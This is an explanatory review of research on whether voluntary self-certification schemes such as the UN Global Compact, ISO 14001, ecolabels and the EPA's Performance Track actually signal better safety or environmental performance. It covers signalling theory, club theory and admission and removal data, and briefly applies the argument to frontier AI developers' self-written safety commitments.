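# Whether voluntary self-certification schemes signal safety performance

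## What self-certification is and what a badge can claim

In self-certification, a firm declares that it, one of its sites or one of its products meets a standard, and no outsider checks this before the firm starts using the certification. The public sees a badge, which here means any logo on a package, certificate on a wall or name on an agency's website. Many badges come from voluntary programmes run by government agencies, trade associations or private bodies such as environmental charities. Some of these organisers check applicants carefully, while others accept the firm's own declaration.

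Governments began adopting voluntary programmes in the mid-1980s. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) estimates that American state and federal agencies operate perhaps as many as 200 voluntary environmental programmes, and that there are more than 300 others across the European Union. Ecolabels, the seals that mark a product as environmentally superior, grew from about a dozen worldwide in the 1990s to more than 450 in 2014 (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2020, *The institutional design of ecolabels*). *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) notes that recent US statutes authorising billions of dollars in spending, including the Inflation Reduction Act, rely heavily on persuasion rather than mandates.

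An agency can often set up a voluntary programme without new legislation, and doing so avoids a fight with industry. The firm gets public recognition and sometimes meetings with senior officials, technical help, lighter oversight or, in some European countries, a tax rebate. These rewards give firms a reason to seek a badge whether or not they deserve it.

Outsiders mostly cannot see how safe a plant or product is, so they would like to rely on the badge. They care about safety performance, meaning measured harm or risk (injuries, accidents, toxic releases, product failures) rather than written policies. Much of the research concerns pollution, in large part because many American facilities must report their toxic releases to a public record, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which researchers can use to compare a facility's badge with its reported releases. These data are also self-reported,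 although the reporting is compulsory.

### The ladder of checking

Programmes differ most in what happens before a firm first uses its badge, so it helps to sort them into ordered levels on that basis.

The least demanding form of self-certification is a signed letter, which is how companies join the United Nations Global Compact, a scheme for responsible business conduct. A company publicly commits itself to the Compact's principles and to being open about its own practices, and its name goes on the list. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013), in *Using the Threat of Scrutiny*, put its membership at nearly 7,700 businesses from 130 countries. Companies have to send in progress reports only after they have the badge, and the Compact expels those that fail to report.

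A self-declaration backed by documents is somewhat stronger than a signed letter. In WasteWise, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company publicly commits to a waste-reduction goal and then files annual progress updates. Kayser and colleagues class both schemes as "commit-and-report", and the company still produces the documents itself. Some companies joined WasteWise and then failed to submit the reports. These tended to be firms with no earlier experience of reporting and little support from upper management.

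Schemes in which an agency screens applications rank higher again, because someone other than the applicant can refuse admission. The EPA's Performance Track admitted facilities that had a working environmental management system, a record of sustained compliance with the law, and commitments to better performance and public reporting.

The next form is an audit within an industry's own scheme. Meidinger (2001), in *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*, describes how American trade associations in forestry and chemicals at first resisted outside auditors, arguing that a firm's commitment to meet the standard should be enough. They gradually relented because the public had limited trust in self-certification. The forestry association's Sustainable Forestry Initiative introduced "voluntary verification", which let members choose whether to hire an auditor. The auditor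 could come from outside the industry, but the association still wrote the standard.

The top level is third-party verification, in which a body independent of both the firm and its trade association does the checking. The Forest Stewardship Council, whose label appears on timber and paper, has required it. Governments also use it. McAllister's *Harnessing Private Regulation* analysed eight such programmes that six US federal agencies had set up.

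Even the highest level of certification has weaknesses. The audited firm generally pays the auditor, which leaves the auditor's independence open to challenge. The label was also supposed to provide enough information on its own, and Meidinger found that certification programmes had not adopted public access to information, the safeguard that government regulators rely on most.

The ladder also measures only how hard someone checks, not what they check for. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires independent auditors for registration, so it stands on the same rung as the Forest Stewardship Council. But the council's auditors apply rules about how to treat a forest, while an ISO 14001 auditor checks that a firm has a system for assigning responsibility, planning, monitoring and correcting itself. The firm may set its own environmental targets. An auditor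 could therefore correctly confirm that a heavily polluting plant has an excellent system for managing its pollution.

"Low-barrier" usually refers to the lower part of the ladder, the signed letter and the self-declaration with documents. Several of the best-studied programmes are in the middle, including the Voluntary Protection Programs, through which the US government recognises workplaces for their safety management, and Performance Track. Evidence from these programmes applies to low-barrier schemes by inference. If a badge that an agency screened turns out to be a poor indicator of performance, one that nobody screened is less likely to be a good one.

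### Three claims behind one logo

A firm that displays a badge may be claiming any of three things, and the logo rarely shows which.

A firm that displays a badge may be claiming that it meets a rule. An inspector could check whether this is true by comparing the site with the rule. The inspection would provide no information about other firms, and if the rule is undemanding, nearly every firm might pass.

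A badge holder may be claiming to be safer than its peers. Establishing this requires comparing members with similar firms outside the programme, not just inspecting the holder.

The claim may instead be that joining made the firm safer. Testing that requires safety figures from before and after the firm joined, and some idea of what would have happened if it had stayed out.

An invented example shows how the last two can differ. Ten of a region's twenty factories join a safety programme. The ten that stay out have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, both before and after the others join. If the joiners had 2 injuries per 100 workers before joining and still have 2 afterwards, the badge marks safer factories, but the programme did not make them safer. The gap is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined. If the joiners instead began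 at 5 and fell to 3 because of changes they made under the programme, that fall is a programme effect, a change in performance that joining caused. Someone who sees only the later figures (2 against 5, or 3 against 5) cannot tell whether the gap comes from selection or from the programme.

Now suppose the factories that join are the region's worst, with 8 injuries per 100 workers, and they join because bad publicity has made a respectable logo valuable to them. Economists call it adverse selection when a badge attracts worse performers because they gain most from looking good. If the programme then lowers their rate to 7, it has prevented injuries, but a job-seeker who took the badge as a sign of safety would still end up in a more dangerous factory than one who ignored it.

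A ministry deciding whether to fund a programme needs evidence of a programme effect. Resources' *Eco-Certification in Developing Countries* argues that schemes which mainly attract producers who are already green will not change what producers do and will bring limited environmental benefits. A buyer choosing between two suppliers, however, can rely on selection alone. If only safe firms join, the badge is informative even if the programme doesn't make any of them safer.

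Real data are harder to interpret than the factory example. Coglianese and Nash report that firms in voluntary programmes tend to be larger than non-participants, to have higher toxic releases and to face more regulation. A large plant will usually release more than a small one because it makes more, so testing for adverse selection requires comparing plants of similar size and trade. The assumption that non-members' performance stays the same can also fail. Kayser and colleagues cite an argument by Lyon and Maxwell that non-members may pick up the know-how a programme spreads, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the programme's effect.

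Firms also join for reasons that have little to do with whether their safety is good or bad. Meidinger writes that company officials told interviewers they had "no real choice" about environmental certification, and that Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler had all set timetables for their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001. If a parts maker gets certified because Ford requires it, the badge is mostly evidence that the company supplies Ford.

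### Why strict and lax programmes look alike

Outsiders can't easily see how strict a programme is, which makes it hard for a buyer to discount the signed letters and trust the audits. Darnall and Carmin (2005), in *Greener and cleaner?*, studied the rules of American voluntary environmental programmes to examine whether the programmes send accurate signals about their participants. Delmas and Keller (2005) report that Darnall and Carmin identified more than 200 programmes in the United States.

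They compared programmes on their administrative, environmental performance and conformance requirements, and identified four types that varied in rigour. One was the voluntary reporting programme, which is similar to the commit-and-report schemes at the bottom of the ladder. Kayser and colleagues, drawing on the same research, say that over a third of US programmes required participants to issue a basic statement of commitment and submit a progress report. Most of these programmes also published members' names on a website, so members received public recognition even where there was little checking.

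Darnall and Carmin's main finding is that outsiders have little information to tell these four types apart, so a lax programme can pass for a strict one and its members can enjoy a reputation that members of stricter programmes earned. Without monitoring or sanctions, a firm in a lax programme can also free-ride, taking the benefits of membership without meeting the requirements. Delmas and Keller say most voluntary programmes lack explicit sanctions against free riders. Darnall and Carmin thought the confusion could in time threaten the viability of voluntary programmes, presumably because a firm has little reason to meet the requirements of a demanding badge if the public cannot distinguish it from a lax one.

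Their evidence is limited to written rules, which show that a member could shirk, but performance data is needed to show that members actually do.

*The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2014) reviewed the rules of more than 400 programmes worldwide and again found wide variation that consumers struggle to detect. It also explained why one strong rule cannot make up for a weak one. Members can ignore strong standards if monitoring is weak, and organisers of a programme with weak standards can advertise improvements that its rules never required.

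A 2020 study of 189 ecolabels shows what an outsider would have to look up: whether the label sets performance targets and demands data, whether independent auditors return regularly, whether a firm that falls short must file a plan of correction, and whether the public hears about it. Few shoppers know these things. The European Union's flower label is the most widely recognised in Europe, yet 40% of people in the United Kingdom said they did not know exactly what it meant.

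Darnall and colleagues therefore proposed using a label's sponsor as a shortcut for judging its rules. Labels from independent organisations had the strongest rules and labels from industry associations the weakest, with government labels in between but closer to industry's. The ranking is useful, but the data came largely from a survey in which the labels' managers described their own rules. Government sponsorship is also less reassuring than one might expect, which matters because governments sponsor so many of these schemes. Of the 63 American and international programmes whose managers answered a survey for Mil-Homens (2002), in *Voluntary Environmental Initiatives*, 60% had a government sponsor and 11% an industry one.

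A badge with lax entry rules can still carry some information. Kayser and colleagues argued that joining the Global Compact invites scrutiny from activists and journalists, so a firm with something to hide may prefer to stay out. Their data partly support this. Companies that already had the capacity to report were more likely to join, and companies that had published misleading disclosures were less likely to, especially if they had previously been little known or had headquarters in a country with strong norms of corporate transparency. In those conditions, the badge signals a willingness to be scrutinised. That is of some use to a buyer, but it is a claim about candour, and a candid firm can still have a poor accident record.

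The same difficulty now arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the safety assurance they offer the public consists of commitments and policies that they wrote themselves, largely by choice, and such an assurance ranks near the bottom of the ladder unless someone outside the company checks it. *AI Certification* (2021) treats symbolic adoption, in which an organisation takes on a certificate without changing its practice, as a particular concern in AI, but holds that a properly designed programme can tie the certificate to actual practice. People judging a developer's assurance also have less evidence than people living near a chemical plant, because no public record of harm from AI is as long-running or as uniform as the TRI. It is therefore hard to find out, even afterwards, whether the companies that promised the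 most were the safer ones.

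## Theory: when a voluntary badge separates safe firms from unsafe ones

Outsiders who cannot measure a firm's safety may still learn something about it from whether the firm takes a voluntary badge, if safe and unsafe firms choose differently. Economists have worked out the conditions under which the two types of firm do so.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, trace the problem to the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 that a market can slide towards low quality when buyers cannot observe quality. For example, a buyer who can't tell careful contractors from careless ones offers all of them a price that reflects average quality. Because being careful costs money, some careful contractors find that price too low and leave the market, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Careful contractors would pay for a way to stand out, but careless ones would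 like to stand out in the same way.

Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal can work if it is harder or more expensive to obtain for those who lack the quality than for those who have it. In his best-known example, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability if studying is easier for able people, even if the course taught nothing useful. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs* (2013) applies this argument to voluntary environmental programmes. They expect credible programmes to attract mainly firms that were already doing more than the law required. Such a selection effect would be enough for a buyer, who only needs to identify the better firms.

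### The separating condition

Suppose a badge is worth an amount B to any firm that holds it, counting extra sales, good publicity and lighter inspections. Safe firms join and unsafe firms stay out if

cost to a safe firm ≤ B < cost to an unsafe firm.

A voluntary badge is a separating signal if only safe firms gain by joining the scheme. This assumes that each firm knows how safe it is and joins only if it gains.

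If a badge is worth 10 and its only requirement is a form that costs 2 to fill in, safe and unsafe firms each gain 8 by joining. Both join, so an outsider who sees the badge learns nothing about which kind of firm holds it. The signed letter at the bottom of the ladder is roughly in this position.

Making the form more expensive doesn't separate the two firms, because both still join at a cost of 9 and neither joins at 11. They can separate only if their costs differ. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) cites estimates that setting up an ISO 14001 management system and hiring an auditor costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. That cost probably discourages firms that don't care about their environmental reputation. But firms with poor compliance records can adopt the standard if they pay for the system, and the estimates alone give no reason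 to think that a dirty plant pays more than a clean one.

The badge can cost safe firms less because the standard requires something they already have, such as guards on all their machines. A programme can also create a cost difference by checking its members. Suppose it catches an unsafe member with probability q and charges it a penalty F. The unsafe firm now expects to pay 2 + qF for a badge worth 10, so it stays out only if qF exceeds 8. Catching one unsafe firm in ten (q = 0.1) with a penalty of 100 is enough, since qF is then 10. The safe firm still pays 2 and gains 8.

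The same check can also wrongly fail a safe firm. If it does so with probability e, the safe firm's expected cost rises to 2 + 100e, and the firm will join only if e is no more than 8%. A heavy penalty therefore requires a fairly accurate check, or it will deter the safe firms that the programme is meant to attract.

A more valuable badge needs stronger checks or larger penalties to keep unsafe firms out. If a government starts giving badge holders preference in its contracts and B rises from 10 to 50, qF has to exceed 48. If the check and penalty stayed the same, every unsafe firm would claim the badge.

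A voluntary programme may be unable to impose a penalty of 100, because a firm can usually leave to escape punishment. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a working paper also called *Green Clubs*, point out that expulsion may therefore be the only penalty available. Expulsion is weak if the badge matters for only one year. If an unsafe firm loses just the 10 when caught, it will stay out only if q is above 80%.

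Expulsion works better when firms expect to use the badge for many years. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, a firm that the programme expels can never return, and members stay honest if

yearly profit from honest membership ≥ ((1 − δ)(1 − q) / q) × yearly saving from cheating,

where δ is the weight a firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, honest membership must earn at least 0.9 times what a firm would save by cheating. If the programme catches only one cheat in a hundred, it must earn almost ten times the saving. So a programme that rarely checks can keep its members honest only if the badge is extremely profitable for them.

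These examples all treat B as fixed, although it depends on what outsiders believe. If customers realised that unsafe firms held a badge as often as safe ones, they would stop rewarding it and B would fall towards zero. But outsiders struggle to tell lax programmes from strict ones, so an uninformative badge can stay valuable for a long time.

### What an admission rate can show

Outsiders rarely know q, F or the firms' costs, but they can sometimes find out a programme's admission rate, the share of applicants that it accepts. That rate alone puts an upper limit on how much the screening could have helped.

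Suppose a share p of applicants is safe and the programme admits a share a of all applicants, where a is at least p. Out of 100 applicants, 100p are safe, so however good the screening, the 100a firms admitted include at most 100p safe ones. The safe share of those admitted is therefore at most p/a, and it reaches that limit only if the programme rejects only unsafe firms. The safe share is lowest if the programme rejects only safe firms. When half the applicants are safe (p = 0.5), the limits are as follows.

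| Admission rate | Ceiling: safe share if the programme rejects only unsafe firms | Floor: safe share if it rejects only safe firms |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 83% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

When a scheme accepts 99% of applicants, the quality of its screening hardly affects who becomes a member, because even the best possible inspectors would reject only one applicant in a hundred.

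A badge can still be informative when the admission rate is high, because p is the safe share of applicants, not of the whole industry. Suppose an industry has 50 safe firms and 50 unsafe ones. All the safe firms apply, but 45 of the unsafe ones don't because they expect to fail. Now 50 of the 55 applicants are safe, so p is 91%, and the programme could admit every applicant and still have a mostly safe membership. With the check and penalty from the earlier example, no unsafe firm would apply. To find out whether a high admission rate reflects deterrence or lax screening, a researcher has to compare the applicants with the firms that didn't apply.

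A low admission rate can also mislead. If half of a programme's applicants are safe and it rejects half of all applicants for incomplete paperwork, the formula puts the upper limit on the safe share of members at 100%. But if complete paperwork is unrelated to accidents, only 50% of members will be safe, the same share as among applicants, and the badge will give no information about safety.

### When silence is bad news

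Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, concluded that when firms can prove what they claim, those that never apply still reveal something about themselves. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) explain in *Label Confusion* that even a firm with unfavourable information wants to prove that it isn't hiding something worse.

In a hypothetical example, five firms have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, and each can publish its true figure at no cost. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 3. The firms with 1 and 2 injuries look better if they publish, so they do. Outsiders then assume that a silent firm has 4 injuries, the average of those left, so the firm with 3 publishes. The average among silent firms rises to 4.5, and the firm with 4 publishes. Only the worst firm remains silent, and everyone can work out its figure. Economists call this unravelling.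 If it worked in practice, outsiders would learn as much from a missing badge as from a badge, and governments would not need to make disclosure compulsory.

The argument depends on disclosure being free. Suppose the expense of publishing hurts a firm as much as appearing to have 0.75 more injuries. The firm with 4 injuries would then rather let outsiders assume it has 4.5, so it stays silent, as does the worst firm. The three safest firms still publish, but unravelling stops there.

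Outsiders also have to understand what firms disclose. Zhang and colleagues model two AI companies that each sell either a more reliable or a less reliable system. The reliable system costs more to make and runs more slowly. Its maker can buy a certificate that is always truthful, but only some users can interpret it, while all users notice the delay. If reliability is worth 10 to a user, the delay reduces the system's value by 3, and 20% of users understand the certificate, then users on average see the reliable system as worse by 1 (0.2 × 10 − 3), although it is actually better for them by 7. Under some conditions, both companies in the model sell the unreliable system even though society would be better off if one of them sold the reliable one.

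The most damaging problem for self-certification is that outsiders may be unable to check the claim. If they can't, a firm with 5 injuries can report 1 as easily as a firm that really has 1. Every firm can then publish the same flattering number, so sensible outsiders ignore it. Silence also stops being suspicious, because a firm that publishes nothing is no more likely to be dangerous than one that publishes a figure. An unverified declaration becomes informative again only if someone might later expose a false one and penalize the firm. In the separating condition, q is the chance of exposure and F is the penalty.

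### Badges as clubs

In Spence's argument, firms are safe or unsafe before the badge exists, whereas in club theory they choose to invest in good performance if they get enough in return. Potoski and Prakash adapted club theory from James Buchanan's 1965 work on the economics of shared goods, such as golf clubs. Only members may use the badge, and one member's use of it does not leave less for the others. The main cost of membership is meeting the programme's standard, and any fee is usually a minor part.

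Potoski and Prakash assume that some firms would do more for the environment if outsiders rewarded them, and that some outsiders want to reward such firms but cannot identify them. A programme can connect the two groups if it has a demanding standard and "swords", their term for outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. Without these, enough members may free-ride to damage the badge's reputation.

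The theory predicts that a stricter standard will get more from each member but attract fewer members. A larger membership makes the badge better known, which raises its value for everyone who holds it, but if every firm holds the badge, it cannot show which ones perform best. Some programmes try to avoid this trade-off by awarding grades. LEED, which certifies buildings, has four levels from Certified to Platinum.

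In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA cannot offer businesses much for joining its voluntary programmes, because it is politically risky to reward businesses that it also regulates. They predict that participation will stay low in all but the most inconsequential programmes. If they are right, an outsider who sees a long membership list should suspect that the government badge requires little.

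Outsiders may also punish firms that lack a badge but not reward those that have one. Potoski and Prakash suggest that investors might treat a chemical company this way once its competitors have joined a programme. Safe and unsafe companies would then both have a strong reason to join, and the badge would show little more than that its holder belongs to the industry.

In van 't Veld and Kotchen's version of the theory, all firms are identical, and a member cheats whenever cheating pays. Each new member adds to the cost of running a large club, which reduces what honest members earn. They find that if customers never learn of expulsions, firms keep joining until honesty no longer pays. Customers foresee this, so they trust an open club only if its monitoring is perfect. If customers do learn of expulsions, firms have a reason to stop joining earlier, because a wave of cheating would become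 public and make the badge worthless. Imperfect monitoring can then be enough for customers to trust the club. This implies that a programme which removes members quietly gives up much of the benefit of removing them.

### The Groucho effect

Club theory implies that a standard should be demanding, but outsiders often don't know how demanding a standard is. Harbaugh and colleagues modeled this situation with an entirely honest badge, which a firm can display only if its product meets the standard. The badge costs the same for every firm that qualifies. Each firm knows its own quality and the standard, but consumers know neither, so when they see a badge they have to guess whether the product is good or the standard is easy.

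Suppose that quality and the standard are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing a badge, consumers expect both to be 0.5. A badge means that quality is the higher of the two numbers. The higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3, so consumers raise their estimate of quality to 2/3 and lower their estimate of the standard to 1/3. If they had known the standard, a badge would on average have raised their estimate of quality to 3/4. Measured by mean squared error, the badge removes half of consumers' uncertainty about quality when they know the standard, but only a third when they don't.

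If a notoriously dirty company displays a green label, people conclude that the label must be easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues named this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. The effect is strongest for firms with bad reputations, so a firm that has improved may be unable to prove it with a badge, although it has the most to gain from doing so. Its use of the label can also make the label less credible for other holders. Reputable firms therefore have a reason to avoid labels that disreputable firms use, while disreputable firms have a reason to adopt the labels that reputable firms use.

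Adding labels makes each one less informative. When consumers cannot rank the standards, any label proves only that a product met the easiest of them. With four labels and the same assumptions as before, the expected quality of a labelled product falls from 0.67 to 0.58. Harbaugh and colleagues counted more than 30 labels for forest products alone. With 30 labels, expected quality is 0.52, barely above the 0.5 that consumers would expect with no label information. Firms with good reputations may still pay for a label, because consumers would think very badly of them without one.

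Organisations that sell certificates may not want to raise their standards. Harbaugh and colleagues describe a 1999 result by Lizzeri, in which a profit-seeking certifier often picks the lowest standard it can. Nearly every firm can then qualify, and nearly every firm pays because a firm without the certificate looks terrible.

Harbaugh and colleagues suggest remedies such as mandatory labelling and campaigns that make one label the expected one. They think the model fits consumer markets better than trade between businesses, where buyers have strong reasons to learn what each standard requires. The model probably overstates how well self-certification works, because it assumes that firms make no false claims.

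### Scrutiny in place of an audit

The theory so far gives little reason to expect a pledge that nobody audits to separate safe firms from unsafe ones. The main counter-argument, from Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell, is that the scrutiny that comes with joining the Global Compact can keep out firms with something to hide. They assume that critics pay attention to new members and can recognise a misleading record, and that exposure hurts the firm. A firm with something to hide then has more to lose by joining than a candid one, even though both sign the same letter.

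To test this, Kayser and colleagues measured how misleading each company's disclosures were, using data from Trucost, a firm that sells environmental profiles of companies to investors. They took the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company had published and subtracted the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators covered. A company that published half of its indicators, which covered only 10% of its damage, would score 40 percentage points. A high score means the company looks open but leaves out its most damaging impacts.

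The sample covered 2,019 companies in 41 countries, of which 109 joined the Compact between 2004 and 2008. A typical company had a 1.73% chance of joining in a given year. The chance was 1.19%, almost a third lower, for a company whose disclosures were one standard deviation more misleading. Where financial reporting standards were very weak, misleading disclosure made no apparent difference to whether a company joined.

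This is evidence that an unaudited pledge can deter some of the wrong firms, but not reliably. Georg Kell, then the Compact's executive director, said he believed that 85% of participants were not truly committed to improving. Companies that did more environmental damage were also more likely to join. An outsider who took membership as a sign of low pollution would have been misled, even if members were on average more candid about their pollution.

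The role of activists is less certain than the theory suggests. The 2013 draft found no statistically significant evidence that misleading companies were more reluctant to join in countries with many environmental groups. A later version, *Supply chain screening without certification* (Kayser, Maxwell and Toffel, 2014), used 2,043 firms in 42 countries and reported stronger deterrence where activist pressure was stronger. The 2016 revision of *Signaling without Certification* (2014) used an expanded sample of nearly 2,600 companies and treats membership as a possible signal of environmental management capabilities, which is a broader claim than that it signals candour.

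In the model in *Watching the Watchers* (2019), independent monitoring, though imperfect, helps firms keep their pledges where no trustworthy certification exists. But monitors need something to compare a pledge with. Kayser and colleagues could identify misleading companies only because Trucost had estimated each company's environmental damage, including damage the company had left out of its reports.

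## Admission and membership records: the EPA's Performance Track

The EPA's National Environmental Performance Track ran from 2000 to 2009 and kept unusually full records of who applied, who got in and who left. The agency called it a "flagship" programme and described its members as top environmental performers. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) used the programme's records, interviews and a survey to find out whether members deserved that description. The EPA paid for part of the research.

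Performance Track followed StarTrack, a stricter regional scheme that the EPA's New England office ran in the late 1990s. StarTrack members audited themselves every year and hired an outsider to certify the audits every third year. The office wrote to 1,300 potential members, but by 1999 only 15 facilities were taking part. EPA officials wanted a national programme that cost less to join, and at first they let members audit their own management systems.

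The officials also planned two tiers, an Achievement Track for good facilities and a Stewardship Track for better ones. They could not decide what the higher tier should require, and some worried that creating it would imply that existing members were not at the top. The higher tier never opened, and facilities in the entry tier became members of Performance Track.

### What applicants had to show

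A facility had to meet four criteria. It needed a working environmental management system of the kind ISO 14001 requires. It needed a record of complying with environmental law. It had to show past improvements on two environmental measures and promise improvements on four, all beyond what the law required (facilities with fewer than 50 employees could promise two). Finally, it had to tell its local community about its environmental activities and respond to the community's concerns.

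None of these criteria compared a facility with its competitors. Each facility chose its own targets from a list of categories, and the EPA said only that they should be "significant". A plant could in principle qualify by promising small savings of water, energy and materials, even if it released more toxic chemicals than most of its industry.

The compliance check was the most thorough part of the process. According to the EPA's late-2008 *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff searched enforcement databases and then consulted regional and state enforcement officials and the Department of Justice. A facility was ineligible if it had a conviction for an environmental crime in the past five years, three significant violations in three years, or one unresolved significant violation. A facility with one or two resolved violations could still get in. The EPA argued that large plants face so many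 rules that even the best of them occasionally break one.

For the other three criteria, the agency relied mainly on the applicant's own account. The application form ran to 29 pages, with more than 50 pages of instructions, and a senior manager signed it to certify that it was accurate. The EPA did not visit facilities before admitting them, but its staff made about 250 visits to members over the life of the programme, which admitted 783 facilities. On everything except legal compliance, admission was therefore close to self-declaration, supported by documents that officials read.

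Members could fly a Performance Track flag and use the logo, and they met senior EPA officials. The agency also gave them low priority for routine inspections, let them store hazardous waste for longer and accepted some air pollution reports less often. In 2004 the EPA estimated that these concessions would save members only about $700,000 in total over three years. Coglianese and Nash put this at about $1,350 a year per facility, though with some 300 members at the time the figure is closer to $800. In a survey of members that the EPA commissioned in 2006, regulatory incentives came last among twelve possible reasons for joining. Most of the value of membership lay in recognition and good relations with regulators, which can benefit a mediocre plant as much as an excellent one.

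### Who got in

The EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants (75%) to Performance Track. Even if it had rejected no top performers, their share would have been only a third higher among members than among applicants.

Compliance problems accounted for 31% of the applications that the EPA rejected or that facilities withdrew. Weak environmental commitments accounted for 7%, faulty management systems for 6%, and unrelated events such as the sale of a facility for 3%. The EPA's database contains no reason for another 35%. The remaining 18% are unaccounted for, so more than half of the unsuccessful applications have no known explanation.

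Many applicants passed only after the EPA had helped them. A contractor, Industrial Economics, read each application for errors and gaps, and the EPA's regional staff then worked with the facility to correct them. Many applications went through more than one round. Facilities often had not adjusted their figures for changes in production. For example, if a plant doubles its output and its emissions rise by 50%, it has cut emissions per unit by a quarter, but an application that gave only total emissions would show an increase. Staff helped applicants find a suitable adjustment.

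This coaching may have taught some facilities to measure their pollution properly. It also weakened the application as a test, because facilities that fell short could try again with the examiner's help. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the facilities admitted met the letter of the entry rules.

In 2003 EPA staff visited 24 members and found substandard management systems at 15 of them. Each of the 15 had declared on its application that it had a working system, and the EPA had accepted the declaration. Staff may not have chosen the 24 at random, so the true rate among members could have been lower than 63%. But the paper screening had almost never caught the problem. If management systems account for 6% of unsuccessful applications, about 16 applications were unsuccessful for this reason in the programme's whole history.

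The EPA asked facilities with deficient systems to withdraw, and from February 2004 it required an independent assessment of every applicant's system. Problems with the systems then declined. This is fairly direct evidence that outside checking makes declarations more accurate, although the assessors checked procedures and not pollution. Coglianese and Nash note that some academic research questions whether outside certification makes much difference to how well these systems work.

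### Entries and exits

The yearly figures below come from Coglianese and Nash, except for the admission rates, which are calculated from the other figures. The totals include seven applications with no recorded date.

| Year | Applied | Admitted | Admission rate | Removed or refused renewal | Left voluntarily | Members at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 254 | 227 | 89% | 0 | 0 | 227 |
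| 2001 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 1 | 0 | 251 |
| 2002 | 78 | 55 | 71% | 13 | 11 | 282 |
| 2003 | 94 | 62 | 66% | 15 | 18 | 311 |
| 2004 | 95 | 58 | 61% | 15 | 56 | 298 |
| 2005 | 115 | 93 | 81% | 7 | 14 | 370 |
| 2006 | 115 | 69 | 60% | 8 | 14 | 417 |
| 2007 | 201 | 152 | 76% | 7 | 24 | 538 |
| 2008 | 52 | 42 | 81% | 16 | 17 | 547 |
| Total | 1,044 | 783 | 75% | 82 | 154 | 547 |

The EPA accepted 89% of applicants in the first round, its highest rate, and about 71% afterwards. The rate did not fall steadily as the programme matured, and the requirement for an independent assessment did not obviously lower it. Some facilities with weak systems may have stopped applying, which would keep the rate high even as the standard rose.

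The EPA removed or refused to renew 82 facilities over the whole programme, about one in ten of those ever admitted. This total comes from a table in Coglianese and Nash's article, and the EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same number. Elsewhere in the article, Coglianese and Nash give a total of 49, citing a chapter they published in 2006. That is almost certainly an earlier count that stopped during 2005, since their table shows 44 removals by the end of 2004 and 51 by the end of 2005.

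That is roughly 3% of members a year. We can't infer from this rate how likely the EPA was to catch a poor performer, because nobody knows how many members were poor performers. Most removals did not follow the discovery of pollution. Among the 49 early cases, the most common reason was failure to submit an annual report, followed by a deficient management system. Violations of environmental law and problems with commitments were less common.

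Almost twice as many members left voluntarily as were removed. The largest group left in 2004, when the first three-year memberships expired and about a quarter of the original members did not reapply. Managers of departing facilities most often said the facility had closed, been sold or reorganised. Others found the reporting burdensome or saw too little value in membership. Members that expected to fail renewal could also let their membership lapse, so the number of removals may understate how many no longer qualified.

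The remaining facilities were an unrepresentative sample of American industry. Five organisations owned 142 of the final 547 members, including 37 post offices and 36 Johnson & Johnson facilities. In 2005 about half of the members held no major environmental permit. A post office may deserve its place on a list of top environmental performers for saving energy, but its inclusion is little evidence of how a chemical plant on the same list performs.

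### How members compared with other facilities

The most favourable comparison for the programme is between the applicants it accepted and those it did not. Coglianese and Nash report an analysis of about 200 applicants that had to file reports with the TRI. On average, the accepted applicants' toxic releases were lower by about 850,000 or about 3 million pounds a year, depending on which other characteristics the analysis adjusted for. The figures cover 1988 to 2002, mostly before the programme existed, so the difference is largely a selection effect: the EPA had picked the cleaner applicants, although toxic releases were not a criterion. When the researchers weighted the releases by health risk, or looked at water discharges instead, they found no statistically significant difference.

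Even if accepted applicants perform much better than rejected ones, they may not be top performers in their industry. Suppose that 12 of an industry's 100 plants apply to a programme, and that they rank from 40th to 51st for cleanliness. An agency that admits the best nine has made the best choice among its applicants, but its members rank only 40th to 48th. The agency would need figures for the 88 plants that did not apply to know this, and the EPA did not collect figures for non-applicants.

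The same gap undermined the EPA's claims about progress. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* credited members with saving 3.7 billion gallons of water, while its final report in 2009 gave 2.87 billion. But plants outside the programme also had reason to save water, because water costs money. About 86% of the commitments in one annual report concerned waste, energy, air emissions, water or materials, and in most of these areas a plant can cut its own bills. Coglianese and Nash point out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, that without trends for non-members the EPA could not say what the programme had changed.

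In *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), the EPA's Office of Inspector General used records to compare a random sample of 40 members with their industries. Of the 27 members with usable figures on toxic releases, 22 released less than the average for their sector. On compliance with the law, 22 of 35 did better than average. The office concluded that most members were better than average but that the weaker ones reduced "the integrity and value of the brand".

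Beating the sector average may not show that a facility performed unusually well. If nine plants each release 10 tons and a tenth releases 110, the average is 20 tons and nine of the ten are below it. Where a few heavy polluters pull up a sector's average in this way, it could be ordinary for 22 out of 27 facilities to beat it. Coglianese and Nash add that the auditors did not say how much better than average the members were. In the sample, 19% of facilities had a worse record than their peers on releases and 37% on compliance, so a buyer who relied on the badge would have had a sizeable chance of picking one of them.

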